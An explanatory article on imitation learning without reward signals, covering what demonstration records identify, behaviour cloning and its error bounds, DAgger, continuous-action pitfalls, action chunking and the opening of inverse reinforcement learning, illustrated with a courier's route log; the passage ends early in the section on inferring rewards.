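# Imitation Learning Without Reward Signals: What Demonstrations Reveal and What They Leave Out

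## What a demonstration dataset records and omits

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from records of how someone else acted. The demonstrator may be a person driving a car, an older program playing a game, or the many writers whose text a language model learns to continue. These records come without scores, whereas in reinforcement learning the learner receives a numerical reward after each action and looks for behaviour that brings more reward. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes the goal of imitation as performance close to the demonstrator's on a reward function that the learner never observes.

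Imitation learning is popular because demonstrating a task is often easier than specifying a reward for it. Most people can show a robot how to grasp a cup, but few could write a formula that scores every possible grasp. The resulting dataset records what the demonstrator did in each situation, but not how well it turned out. How much this omission matters depends on what question the data is used to answer and which columns the log contains.

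### States, actions and rewards

The standard model of the setting is the Markov decision process. It has states s (the situations that can arise), actions a, a rule for choosing the starting state, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward r at each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. One run from start to finish is a trajectory, and the number of decisions in it is the horizon, H. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state and may change from step to step.

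The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H. The value of a policy, J(π), is the average return over all the trajectories it produces. The action value Q(s, a) is the average total reward from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. Comparing Q across actions shows which choice is better in that state. For tasks with no fixed end, authors usually shrink later rewards using a discount factor γ slightly below 1. As a rule of thumb, setting γ to 1 − 1/T amounts to expecting the task to last about T steps (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*).

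One more quantity connects behaviour to value. The visitation distribution dₜ(s, a) is the probability that a policy is in state s and takes action a at step t. With it, the value of a policy becomes

J(π) = Σ dₜ(s, a) × r(s, a),

where the sum runs over every step, state and action. The first factor is how often something happens and the second is how good it is. Demonstrations without rewards bear directly on the first factor, for one policy, and leave the second blank.

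### A courier in two worlds

Suppose a courier leaves the same junction 100 times, taking the highway on 80 trips and the side road on 20. Every parcel arrives, and the reward is 1 if it arrives on time and 0 if it is late. The courier makes one decision per trip, always in the same state, so H = 1, and the courier's policy is to take the highway with probability 0.8 and the side road with probability 0.2. Suppose also that the trips could have taken place in either of two worlds, which differ only in how reliable the roads are.

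| | Highway (80 trips) | Side road (20 trips) |
|---|---|---|
| On time in world A | 56 | 18 |
| On time in world B | 72 | 14 |

In world A, deliveries arrive on time 90 per cent of the time by the side road and 70 per cent by the other road. In world B, the figures are reversed. A log that records only the junction and the road taken has the same 100 lines in both worlds. Any learning method that uses only this log must therefore treat the two worlds alike, even though the better road differs. Adding the next state, "parcel at the customer's door", does not help if the log omits the time.

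### Four kinds of record

Datasets differ in how much of each step they record. In statistics, data identify a quantity when an unlimited amount of data, together with the stated assumptions, would leave only one possible value for it. The table shows the results of that test for four common formats.

| Record | One line of the courier's log | What unlimited data identify |
|---|---|---|
| States only (s, s′) | junction, door | How often each state follows another |
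| State-action pairs (s, a) | junction, highway | How often the demonstrator visits each state and takes each action there |
| Triples (s, a, s′) | junction, highway, door | The same, plus the transition probabilities of the actions tried |
| Triples with rewards (s, a, r, s′) | junction, highway, 1, door | The same, plus the average reward of the actions tried |

State-action pairs can supply the next state that triples record explicitly, if the dataset preserves their order. Foster and colleagues work with whole trajectories of state-action pairs, so the state that follows each action appears in the next pair. Shuffling the pairs and dropping the time stamps removes the record of transitions.

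*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) reserves the word "demonstrations" for records that include actions and calls state-only records "observations". State-only records attract interest partly because video is plentiful. They also allow a learner to imitate a demonstrator with a different body. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a slow robot that cannot reproduce a fast robot's movements but may still be able to pass through similar states.

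The loss, however, is large. Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, gives the example of a video of a television that keeps changing channel. A viewer cannot tell whether the set is faulty or someone off screen is using the remote. Schur proves more generally that, with a single demonstrator, different combinations of hidden actions and environment randomness can produce exactly the same sequence of states. In the courier's case, suppose that a camera at the door logs punctuality in world A but nobody logs the road. The camera shows 74 on-time arrivals in 100. The true mixture fits that figure, but so does an even split between a road that is punctual 58 per cent of the time and one that is punctual 90 per cent, and so does a single road at 74 per cent.

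Several demonstrators can resolve the ambiguity. If the channel changes at different rates for different viewers, and viewers affect the television only through the remote, the variation must come from their actions. Schur shows that a learner can recover the hidden actions and their effects, but not the actions' names, if there are at least as many demonstrators as actions and the demonstrators differ enough. A few labelled examples then supply the names. The dataset must also tag each trajectory with its demonstrator, which ordinary internet video may not do reliably.

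Researchers often train a model to produce a "latent action", a compact code for the change from one frame to the next. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that such a code can encode camera and background motion while still reproducing the clip well. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) calls such changes exogenous noise, because they occur independently of the agent's state and action. A new method in *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling* (2026), trained without action labels, cut the error in recovered actions by 57 to 61 per cent on three simulated bodies and by 23 per cent on a simulated humanoid, relative to an earlier method called LAOM. The researchers measured that error by fitting a simple map from the codes to the true actions, so they still needed some true actions.

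A learner can visit each state as often as the demonstrator does and still earn a different reward. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) constructs a two-player game with three states in which two joint policies each spend a third of their time in every state. One earns an average of 2/3 per step and the other loses 1 per step, because the reward depends on which actions the players use to move between states.

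### What triples without rewards identify

With unlimited triples from one demonstrator, most of the work is counting. The share of visits to a state on which the demonstrator took each action gives the policy there. The share of those actions that led to each next state gives the transition probabilities. Counting state-action pairs step by step gives the visitation distribution, and dividing it through recovers the policy again:

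π(a | s) = d(s, a) / Σ d(s, a′), with the sum over all actions a′.

The formula is undefined in states the demonstrator never reached, because the denominator is zero there. *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) proves that policies and visitation distributions correspond one to one when such states are excluded. Bergerault and colleagues prove a similar result for games, that two policies with the same visitation distribution reach the same states and behave identically in them, but the theorem does not cover behavior in other states.

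The transition probabilities can be estimated correctly from demonstrations only if the recorded state contains whatever influenced both the action and what followed. If a courier took the side road only after hearing about a traffic jam on the radio, and the log omits the radio report, the log's transition counts mix the effect of the road with the effect of the traffic.

A larger dataset without rewards cannot reveal the reward either. Murphy writes the probability of a trajectory as a product. Apart from the starting state, each step contributes three factors: the probability of the action under the policy, the probability of the next state, and the probability of the reward given the state, action and next state. Removing the rewards from the record means summing over every value they could have taken, so the third factor becomes 1 and drops out. Two worlds that differ only in that factor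 therefore give the same probability to every reward-free dataset of any size. Worlds A and B are a minimal example of such a pair.

Economists who study repeated choices, such as a farmer's decision each year about which crop to plant, have reached the same conclusion about what their data record. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, note that under their model the transition and choice probabilities fully characterise the observed process. Payoffs have to come from additional assumptions. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2025), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, calculate that a model with n states needs at least n + 1 additional restrictions to pin down payoffs and the discount factor. For the courier, one such assumption would be that the courier knows both roads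 and cares only about punctuality. The preference for the highway would then point to world B, but a courier in world A who dislikes narrow lanes would leave the same log.

### What remains missing, and what reward labels would repair

The most obvious omission is how good the outcomes were, which reward labels would record. An on-time column in the courier's log would distinguish the two worlds, showing 56 punctual highway trips in one and 72 in the other. In longer tasks, labels on whole trajectories also let an analyst estimate the demonstrator's J, and its Q for the actions it tried.

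Reward labels can't cover actions that nobody took. If a third road leaves the junction and the courier never used it, the log has no entry for that road to label. Such a gap can greatly reduce a learner's success even when the goal is fully known. In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained six methods to steer a dot between two rooms joined by a door. On good data, four of the methods reached the goal in 86 to 96 per cent of trials. On a dataset of the same size in which no trajectory passed through the door, those four fell to between 8 and 26 per cent, and a planning method fell from 80 to 34 per cent. The sixth method, HILP, which learns a representation of how many steps separate any two states, succeeded every time on both datasets. The assumptions in a learner's design can therefore sometimes make up for missing data, but nobody can tell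 from the dataset alone when those assumptions will fail.

The dataset also omits how the demonstrator would behave in unvisited states, and recording rewards would not supply this information. In a single-agent task, the omission may be harmless if the learner copies well enough to stay in states the data cover. In a game, an opponent can gain by steering play into states they don't cover. Bergerault and colleagues, adapting an earlier result, show that a learner can therefore be highly exploitable even if it matches the demonstrators' visitation distribution perfectly. In the worst case, the potential loss grows in proportion to the effective length of the game.

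Papers in the field usually call the demonstrator an "expert", and Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis build proficiency into their definition of imitation learning. Foster and colleagues instead stress that their expert is an arbitrary policy that need not be optimal. Their usage suits reward-free data better, because the triples don't show whether the demonstrator was skilled. Reward labels would show this only partly. With them, an analyst could see that the courier in world A favours the worse of the two roads, but not how far the courier falls short of the best possible, since the third road might be better than both.

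Sometimes the evidence of competence comes from how a dataset was collected, not from the data itself. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) observe in *RoboReward* that most large public robot datasets consist mainly of successful episodes. Someone who knows that the collectors favoured successes can infer that a given episode probably succeeded, even though no individual triple records the outcome. The selection is in effect a crude reward label for the whole dataset.

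### Two meanings of "reward information"

Chaudhary and Behera (2025) remark in *From Novelty to Imitation* that reward annotations can be "costly to engineer or difficult to obtain retrospectively". These are separate problems. The first arises when the reward is a scoring function that people know or could write down, which they can apply to old logs at any time. The second arises when the reward is an outcome that someone had to observe when it happened.

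The courier's log has enough information for some goals but not others. If the firm wants to cut tolls and the highway charges 3 euros per trip, it can calculate from the log that 80 highway trips cost 240 euros. But the firm can't use the log to assess punctuality, because nobody recorded whether deliveries arrived on time.

*Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that relies on known reward functions. Exploration programs moved simulated bodies around without a task and stored triples of state, action and next state. The researchers then computed a reward for every triple and trained a policy on the result. For a simulated walker, they scored each dataset separately for standing, walking and running. They nearly solved standing and walking from a single dataset, but running remained further from optimal. Sobal and colleagues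 keep only a learned model of how actions change the state, so a new task requires only a new definition of cost. By reversing the sign of the cost, they made a simulated dot avoid a location it had previously moved toward.

*Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, in which an implanted device sends electrical pulses to the brain. The equipment records neural signals every second but measures the severity of slowed movement, which serves as the reward, only every 120 seconds. A model can use the labelled moments to estimate the severity in between, but no one can go back and measure it.

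Which of the two cases applies depends on what the recorded state includes. If the courier's log had contained departure and arrival times, the firm could have chosen a deadline years later and scored every trip against it. A limited budget can also restrict how many states get labelled. *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) and *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) both address which states in an unlabelled dataset are most worth labelling under a fixed budget. Both assume that someone can still supply the labels.

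Video lets people recover more outcomes afterwards, since a camera may have captured a success that nobody wrote down. *Large Reward Models* (2026) used a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, to score progress in logged robot data, and gave the better-scored examples more weight in training. Success rates were higher than with plain copying on all four real-robot tasks, rising from 47 to 62 per cent for opening a drawer and from 8 to 88 per cent for pulling a tissue from a box. The results depended heavily on the quality of the scorer. With Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model with no special training for scoring, the tissue task reached 95 per cent but the drawer task dropped to 18, well below plain copying. Lee and colleagues tested 22 vision-language models as judges of robot videos and found none that excelled across tasks.

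## Copying the demonstrator's actions

State-action pairs identify how the demonstrator behaves, so their most direct use is to build a policy that behaves the same way. Behaviour cloning does this by supervised learning, with the recorded state as the input and the recorded action as the correct answer. Training uses no reward, yet the resulting policy comes with a guarantee about reward. Researchers have argued since 2010 about how fast that guarantee weakens as tasks get longer.

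### Fitting a policy to recorded actions

The designer first chooses a policy class Π, the set of policies that the learner can represent. For a neural network, this means every possible setting of its weights. A training algorithm then searches the class for the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. It does so by minimising the log loss,

L(π) = Σ log(1 / π(a | s)),

where the sum runs over all recorded pairs. A pair adds nothing to the loss if the policy gives the recorded action probability 1. It adds 0.69 if the probability is one half, and the penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

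On the courier's log, a policy that takes the highway with probability p has a loss of 80 log(1/p) + 20 log(1/(1 − p)). The loss is 69.3 at p = 0.5 and falls to its minimum of 50.0 at p = 0.8, the fraction of trips the courier made by highway. At p = 1 the loss is infinite, because a policy that always takes the highway could not have produced the 20 trips by the side road.

After training, the fitted policy acts in place of the demonstrator. At each step it receives the current state, draws an action from π(a | s) and carries it out, and the environment moves to the next state. Language models can be trained the same way, with the text so far as the state and the next token, a word or part of one, as the action. For continuous actions such as joint torques, designers often minimise the squared distance between the predicted and recorded actions instead of maximising the recorded action's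 likelihood. The two objectives rank policies identically if the policy adds Gaussian noise of a fixed size to its prediction.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning for robots, warns that a policy with low error on recorded actions can still fail when it runs by itself. Success also depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the policy then reaches.

### Why the guarantee needs no reward

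Let P*(τ) be the probability that the demonstrator's policy π* produces trajectory τ, and let P̂(τ) be the same probability for the clone, π̂. The total variation distance, TV, between them is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event. If G(τ) is the average return of trajectory τ, the difference in value is

J(π*) − J(π̂) = Σ [P*(τ) − P̂(τ)] × G(τ).

Suppose that every return lies between 0 and R. The trajectories that the demonstrator produces more often than the clone have a total excess probability of TV, so they add at most R × TV to the gap between the demonstrator's value and the clone's. The other trajectories either leave the gap unchanged or reduce it. The clone's value therefore falls short by at most R × TV. This argument uses only the range of G, so the limit holds for every reward function with returns in that range, including one that the demonstrator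 had in mind but never wrote down.

Suppose a clone of the courier takes the highway with probability 0.75 instead of 0.8. The total variation distance between their route choices is 0.05, so their on-time rates can differ by at most 5 percentage points in any world. In world B, where the highway is the better road, the clone is on time for 85 per cent of deliveries and the courier for 86. In world A, the clone does slightly better, with 75 per cent against the courier's 74.

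The guarantee only covers how well the clone performs relative to the demonstrator. A perfect clone in world A is on time 74 per cent of the time, although a courier who always took the side road would be on time 90 per cent of the time. A close clone cannot do much better than the demonstrator either. Doing much better would require departing from the demonstrator's behaviour, and the log does not show which departures would help.

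Cloning fits single actions, but the guarantee concerns whole trajectories. A trajectory's probability is a product of several factors, and only the action probabilities depend on who is acting. Minimising the log loss is therefore equivalent to choosing the policy that makes the recorded trajectories most likely, as Foster and colleagues point out. The learner can do this without a model of the environment.

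### How small errors compound

A clone trains on states that the demonstrator reached, but it has to act in states that its own actions lead to. If it has a 1 per cent chance of a mistake at each step, its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

How much reward the clone loses in the other 63 per cent of runs depends on what happens after a mistake. Suppose each correct step earns a reward of 1. Averaged over all runs, a clone that gets back on course immediately loses 1 out of a possible 100, while one that never recovers from its first mistake loses 37.

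Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the possible loss grows with the square of the horizon. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short version of the argument. Suppose that the demonstrator is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state at a given step, and that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. Let εₜ be the probability that the clone chooses a different action at step t when it is in a state the demonstrator would visit. In the worst case, an error at step t forfeits the reward for that step and all later ones, H − t + 1 steps in total. Adding up the possible losses gives

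J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ H ε₁ + (H − 1) ε₂ + … + ε_H ≤ H² ε,

where ε is the average error per step. One factor of H counts the chances to make an error and the other counts the steps that an error can spoil. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent, a clone that never recovers loses an average of 4.9 in a task of 100 steps and 18.8 in a task of 200.

Rewards that can arrive at every step are called dense. If returns instead have a limit R regardless of length, as when the only reward is 1 for finishing the task, the same reasoning gives RHε.

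Lecture notes by Vodrahalli (2017), *Imitation Learning*, describe a task in which one mistake can lead to many more. In each round a player sees a picture of a 0 or a 1 and must press button 0 or button 1. In the first round the correct button is the one in the picture. After that, the correct button stays the same if the picture shows 0 and switches if it shows 1. A perfect demonstrator's last press is always correct, so a clone learns to apply the rule to its own last press. After one wrong press, the rule gives the wrong answer every time until a second mistake cancels the first. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote a formula for the expected number of mistakes in a task of this type. With a 1 per cent error rate, the formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 rounds.

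### Asking the demonstrator for more labels

Ross and colleagues proposed to fix the mismatch by collecting labels in the states that the clone reaches. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), starts with ordinary cloning and then repeats a cycle:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits.
2. Ask the demonstrator which action it would have taken in each of those states.
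3. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the combined dataset.

In early rounds, the demonstrator can share control with the learner to avoid labeling states that a poor first policy would reach but a better one never would. After the last round, the designer keeps the policy that performs best on validation data.

The guarantee for DAgger depends on how costly a single mistake is when the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. Foster and colleagues call this the recoverability parameter and define it as

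μ = the largest value of Q*(s, π*(s)) − Q*(s, a) over all states, actions and steps,

where Q* is the demonstrator's action value. Missing a motorway exit costs a good driver a few minutes, so μ is small. Driving off a bridge costs the rest of the journey.

The bound comes from comparing runs in which the learner controls the first t steps and the demonstrator controls the rest. With t = 0 the value is J(π*), and with t = H it is J(π̂). Raising t by one changes a single action, which lowers the value by at most μ if the two policies disagree and has no effect if they agree. Adding up the H changes gives a total loss of at most μHε, where ε is now the error rate in states the learner visits. For H = 100, ε = 1 per cent and μ = 3, the learner loses at most 3, whereas the H² bound allows it to lose everything. If μ is as large as H, DAgger's bound is no better than the one for cloning.

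DAgger uses no rewards. It improves coverage by collecting more action labels where the learner needs them. However, the demonstrator has to remain available to label situations it would not have got into itself. Foster and colleagues note that this is expensive or impossible in many applications, and that cloning from a fixed log remains the dominant practice.

Swamy (2026), in *Efficient Interactive Learning*, proves that methods limited to a fixed dataset face fundamental barriers to preventing compounding errors, which extends the case for interaction beyond particular algorithms. Swamy also shows that a learner can benefit from practising in the environment without querying the demonstrator, given suitable assumptions about value functions.

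### Why longer tasks need not be harder to copy

The H² bound limits how much loss a clone can incur at a given error rate per step. Foster and colleagues ask what that error rate would be after training on n complete trajectories. Under standard theory, it is about log|Π|/n, where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. Substituting this rate into the H² bound gives a loss of about RH log|Π|/n. Both parts of this calculation are correct and neither can be improved by itself, but their worst cases involve different kinds of clone.

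A candidate policy that errs on 1 per cent of steps, spread evenly over a 100-step task, disagrees with the demonstrator somewhere in 63 per cent of trajectories. The chance that ten demonstrations fail to expose it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. In a 10-step task, the chance would be 37 per cent. Longer demonstrations therefore make it easier to rule out policies whose errors would compound.

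Another candidate might err on every step of 1 per cent of trajectories and make no errors on the rest. Its error rate per step is the same, and ten demonstrations will probably not reveal its errors. But it can lose at most 1 per cent of R, because it errs in only 1 per cent of trajectories.

The proof therefore counts trajectories instead of steps. Let ρ be the probability that the clone and a deterministic demonstrator choose differently at least once in a run. This probability is the same whichever one is acting, because their runs are identical until the first disagreement. So the clone's performance in its own states follows from its performance in the demonstrator's states, with no extra factor of H. Its regret, the amount by which its value falls short of the demonstrator's, is at most R × ρ.

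The log loss keeps ρ small. Foster and colleagues measure the distance between the two trajectory distributions by the squared Hellinger distance, which sums the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. After training on n trajectories, it is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n, with probability at least 1 − δ. For a deterministic demonstrator, ρ is at most four times this distance. The final result, with a small adjustment for combining the steps, is

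J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 5 per cent, the regret is at most 14 per cent of R, whether the task takes ten steps or ten thousand. With dense rewards, R equals the horizon H, so the bound grows linearly with H instead of quadratically.

DAgger's comparable bound is μH log|Π|/n, which is no better with dense rewards unless μ is well below 1. Foster and colleagues also prove that no method can do better on every problem. They construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every learner has a regret of at least a constant times H/n, even if it can question the demonstrator and μ is only 1.

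### Conditions on the result

The first condition, realisability, is that the policy class contains the demonstrator's policy. The second, parameter sharing, is that the policy uses the same weights at every step, as most neural network policies do, including language models. If each step has its own separate policy, an error at step 7 gives no information about step 8, and log|Π| grows with H. The table shows how regret scales in each case, omitting constants and minor logarithmic factors. Π₁ is the largest set of policies available at any single step.

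| Demonstrator and policy class | Returns at most R | Dense rewards (R = H) |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, shared parameters | R log\|Π\| / n | H log\|Π\| / n |
| Deterministic, separate policy per step | HR log\|Π₁\| / n | H² log\|Π₁\| / n |
| Stochastic, shared parameters | R √(log\|Π\| / n) | H √(log\|Π\| / n) |

In the second row, DAgger keeps its advantage. A version with the log loss replaces R with μ, which is much smaller than R when mistakes are easy to correct.

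The third row covers demonstrators that sometimes choose at random, like the courier. A single disagreement no longer rules out a candidate, so the learner has to estimate frequencies. With 100 trips, the estimated share of highway trips is typically off by about 4 percentage points, and halving the error takes 400 trips. Regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With dense rewards, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with H², and Foster and colleagues prove that questioning the demonstrator does not avoid this in general. The requirement falls to roughly H if no single action changes the expected return by more than a fixed amount. More generally, regret depends on how much the demonstrator's random choices affect the return, so a courier who picks at random between two equally good roads is easy to match in value.

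Foster and colleagues tested the prediction in Walker2d, where a simulated stick figure earns reward for walking, and BeamRider, an Atari game where the player shoots enemies. The demonstrators were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, and the clones had the same architecture, so realisability held. The researchers varied the horizon from 50 to 500 and rescaled rewards so that the demonstrator always averaged 1. For a given number of demonstrations, regret in Walker2d stayed roughly constant as the horizon grew. In BeamRider it fell slightly, possibly because longer runs contain more state-action pairs.

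The results were less clear-cut in the language experiment, where a small transformer learned to complete strings of three kinds of brackets, closing each one in the correct order. Its regret rose with string length. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task, since longer strings need a more complex policy and hence a larger policy class. In support, they show that the size of the demonstrator network's weights, a rough proxy for complexity, also rose with length. This evidence is indirect, but the explanation is consistent with the theorem, under which regret stays constant only if log|Π| does.

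Realisability probably matters more in practice than the other conditions. If the best policy in the class still errs at a rate of ε per step, more data will not remove the error, and the loss can again reach RHε. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) examines learners that see only part of the state, and reports that regret depended strongly on the horizon for cloning and less so for DAgger. Comparing this with the results of Foster and colleagues, the study suggests that horizon dependence comes mainly from a policy class that cannot express the demonstrator's behaviour, rather than from a shortage of data. Separately, a clone can also go wrong by relying on misleading cues in its input.

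Interaction has other benefits unrelated to the horizon. Foster and colleagues describe a two-step task in which the demonstrator's first action follows a very complicated random pattern, but the second action can correct any first action using a simple rule. A clone trained only on the log must learn the complicated pattern, whereas DAgger can ignore it and learn the correction from a handful of episodes.

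### When actions are continuous

The trajectory argument assumes that the clone can usually choose exactly the same action as the demonstrator. This is realistic for game buttons and brackets, but a clone will almost never reproduce a steering angle to the last decimal place. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple example. A learner with n noise-free samples of a smooth function can predict the function to within about 1/n, yet the probability that a prediction is exactly right is zero. If any difference in action counts as a disagreement, as it does in the trajectory argument, the clone disagrees with the demonstrator in every run, so ρ = 1. The total variation distance between the two sets of trajectories can also be 1. The bound still holds, but it guarantees only that the clone loses at most R.

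The outcome depends instead on whether the environment shrinks or magnifies small deviations. If a deviation of 1 millimetre grows by 5 per cent per step, it reaches 13 centimetres after 100 steps and 17 metres after 200.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that such growth can occur even in stable systems, where the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially both without feedback and under the demonstrator's control. They construct problems with smooth dynamics and a smooth, deterministic demonstrator in which a learner can predict the demonstrator's actions accurately, but its error in use is larger by a factor of at least 1.05^H, up to a ceiling and a constant. The result applies to every learner that outputs a policy that is a smooth function of the current state, possibly with random noise that does not depend on the state.

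The proof uses two possible environments, each with its own demonstrator. Each demonstrator keeps its own environment stable but would destabilise the other, and the learner cannot tell from the recorded trajectories which environment is real. Doing nothing would keep both stable but would imitate the demonstrator poorly. A learner that copies the demonstrator well therefore risks destabilising one of them. If the learner knew the dynamics, it could avoid this problem by considering only policies that keep the system stable.

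Reward labels would not help in this case. The lower bound holds for a single fixed cost function, so it also covers offline reinforcement learning methods that know the cost. The demonstrations don't show how the environment responds to small deviations that the demonstrator never made. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the environment is unstable without control, like a pole balanced on its end, exponential growth in error is unavoidable in the worst case for any learner restricted to the demonstrations, whatever kind of policy it uses.

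These are worst-case results. In Walker2d, which also has continuous actions, cloning showed no loss from longer horizons. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary cloning works well if the demonstrator stabilises the system and the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. Which case applies to a given robot depends on its physics and its data, not just on the number of demonstrations.

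### Action chunking

Most current robot policies predict a sequence of actions, called a chunk, and carry out all or part of it before observing the state again. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) gives the usual justification that fewer decisions mean fewer opportunities for errors to compound.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, explain this by stability. When a clone reacts to every new state, its errors alter the state, and the altered state produces further errors. During a chunk the clone does not react, so a stable system has time to absorb the deviation. They prove that, if the system is stable without feedback and the chunks are long enough, the clone's error in use is at most a constant times its error on the demonstrations, regardless of the horizon. The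 required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the stability constants. Predicting several actions but carrying out only the first does not give this protection.

Some robots do not meet the stability condition, but it often holds when the policy outputs target positions for a robot's hand and a fast low-level controller moves the hand there, because the controller corrects disturbances itself.

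In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested the competing explanations in simulation and on real robots. Their main comparison was with a "delayed" policy, which chooses a new action at every step, as an ordinary clone does, but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. The table gives percentage success rates on some of the simulated tasks. The policy in the last column picks a random delay at each step.

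| Tasks | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

The delayed policies recover most of the benefit of chunking on the Libero tasks, so making fewer decisions cannot be the main reason that chunking works there. Lazzati and colleagues propose that older observations help because less error had built up when they were made, so they look more like the training data. Their theory supports this for smooth, deterministic environments. In the worst case, an ordinary clone's error grows like 2^H over a task of H steps, while acting on information up to k steps old, through either chunks or delays, reduces the growth to (k + 1)^(H/k). For a task of 20 steps and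 k = 10, the growth factor falls from about a million to 121.

Part of the benefit of chunking comes from how people give demonstrations. When opening a drawer, the human demonstrators paused at the handle for several steps before pulling. A policy that receives only the current image has no record of how long it has waited, so it mixes waiting and pulling at random and drifts away from the demonstrated path. A policy that acts on an older image can reproduce the pause. Chunking also helped on tasks where the current observation predicted the demonstrator's actions about as well as an older one did, so pauses explain only some of the gain.

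On Tool Hang, a fixed delay performs much worse than chunking, while a random delay performs almost as well as chunking. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that a chunked policy acts as an ensemble, a group of predictors whose errors partly cancel out. The policy learns to predict each action from several earlier observations, and varying the delay uses all those predictions.

### Adding noise while the demonstrator acts

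Chunking changes only the policy, so it cannot keep a clone from failing in an environment that is unstable without feedback. For that case, Zhang and colleagues change how the data is collected. While the demonstrator acts, the equipment adds a small random disturbance to each action before carrying it out. The dataset records the intended action, without the disturbance. The disturbances push the system slightly off course, so the dataset includes examples of the demonstrator correcting small deviations in the directions where they would otherwise grow.

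Zhang and colleagues recommend training on a mixture of clean and disturbed runs. Noise shifts the average path away from the demonstrator's usual path, and they prove that a learner trained only on disturbed runs can be left with an error that more data does not remove. Their guarantee also assumes smooth dynamics and a demonstrator who can bring the system back after a small disturbance.

Unlike DAgger, this procedure collects all its data before training and never has to run a half-trained policy. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, a large enough disturbance worked about as well as methods that collect data in repeated rounds. In Humanoid, a harder simulated task, DAgger sometimes did worse than simple noise because its early policies performed so badly that they led to unhelpful states.

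## Inferring the reward, and predicting behaviour in changed conditions

A clone of the courier is reliable only under the conditions in which the courier made the trips. If the city puts a toll on the highway, the clone will keep taking it 80 per cent of the time, because the log contains no trips under a toll. Predicting the courier's response requires some idea of what the courier was trying to achieve. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour.

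Economists study the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how the two fields independently reached nearly the same equations. Machine learning researchers mostly want a reward for training an agent, while economists want to forecast the effects of untried policies. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, so there is no data on how Danes would behave under a low tax. Gillingham and colleagues inferred car owners' preferences from their choices under the high tax, then simulated other tax policies. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax left most citizens better off, raised more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

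The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Barnes and colleagues fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and its recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Both projects needed assumptions about how people choose, because behaviour alone does not determine the reward behind it.

### From rewards to choices

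If we make the simplest assumption, that the demonstrator always takes the best action, demonstrations reveal very little about the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that a constant reward is consistent with any behaviour, since it makes every action optimal. Doubling every reward, or adding 5 to each, also leaves the best policy unchanged. The assumption also doesn't fit a demonstrator who splits trips 80 to 20 between two roads rather than always taking the single best one.

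Most methods therefore assume noisy optimality: the demonstrator takes better actions more often, but takes worse ones sometimes. The usual formula is

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/λ),

where the sum runs over all actions a′ and λ sets the amount of noise. When λ is close to zero the demonstrator nearly always picks the best action, and when λ is very large the choice is nearly random.

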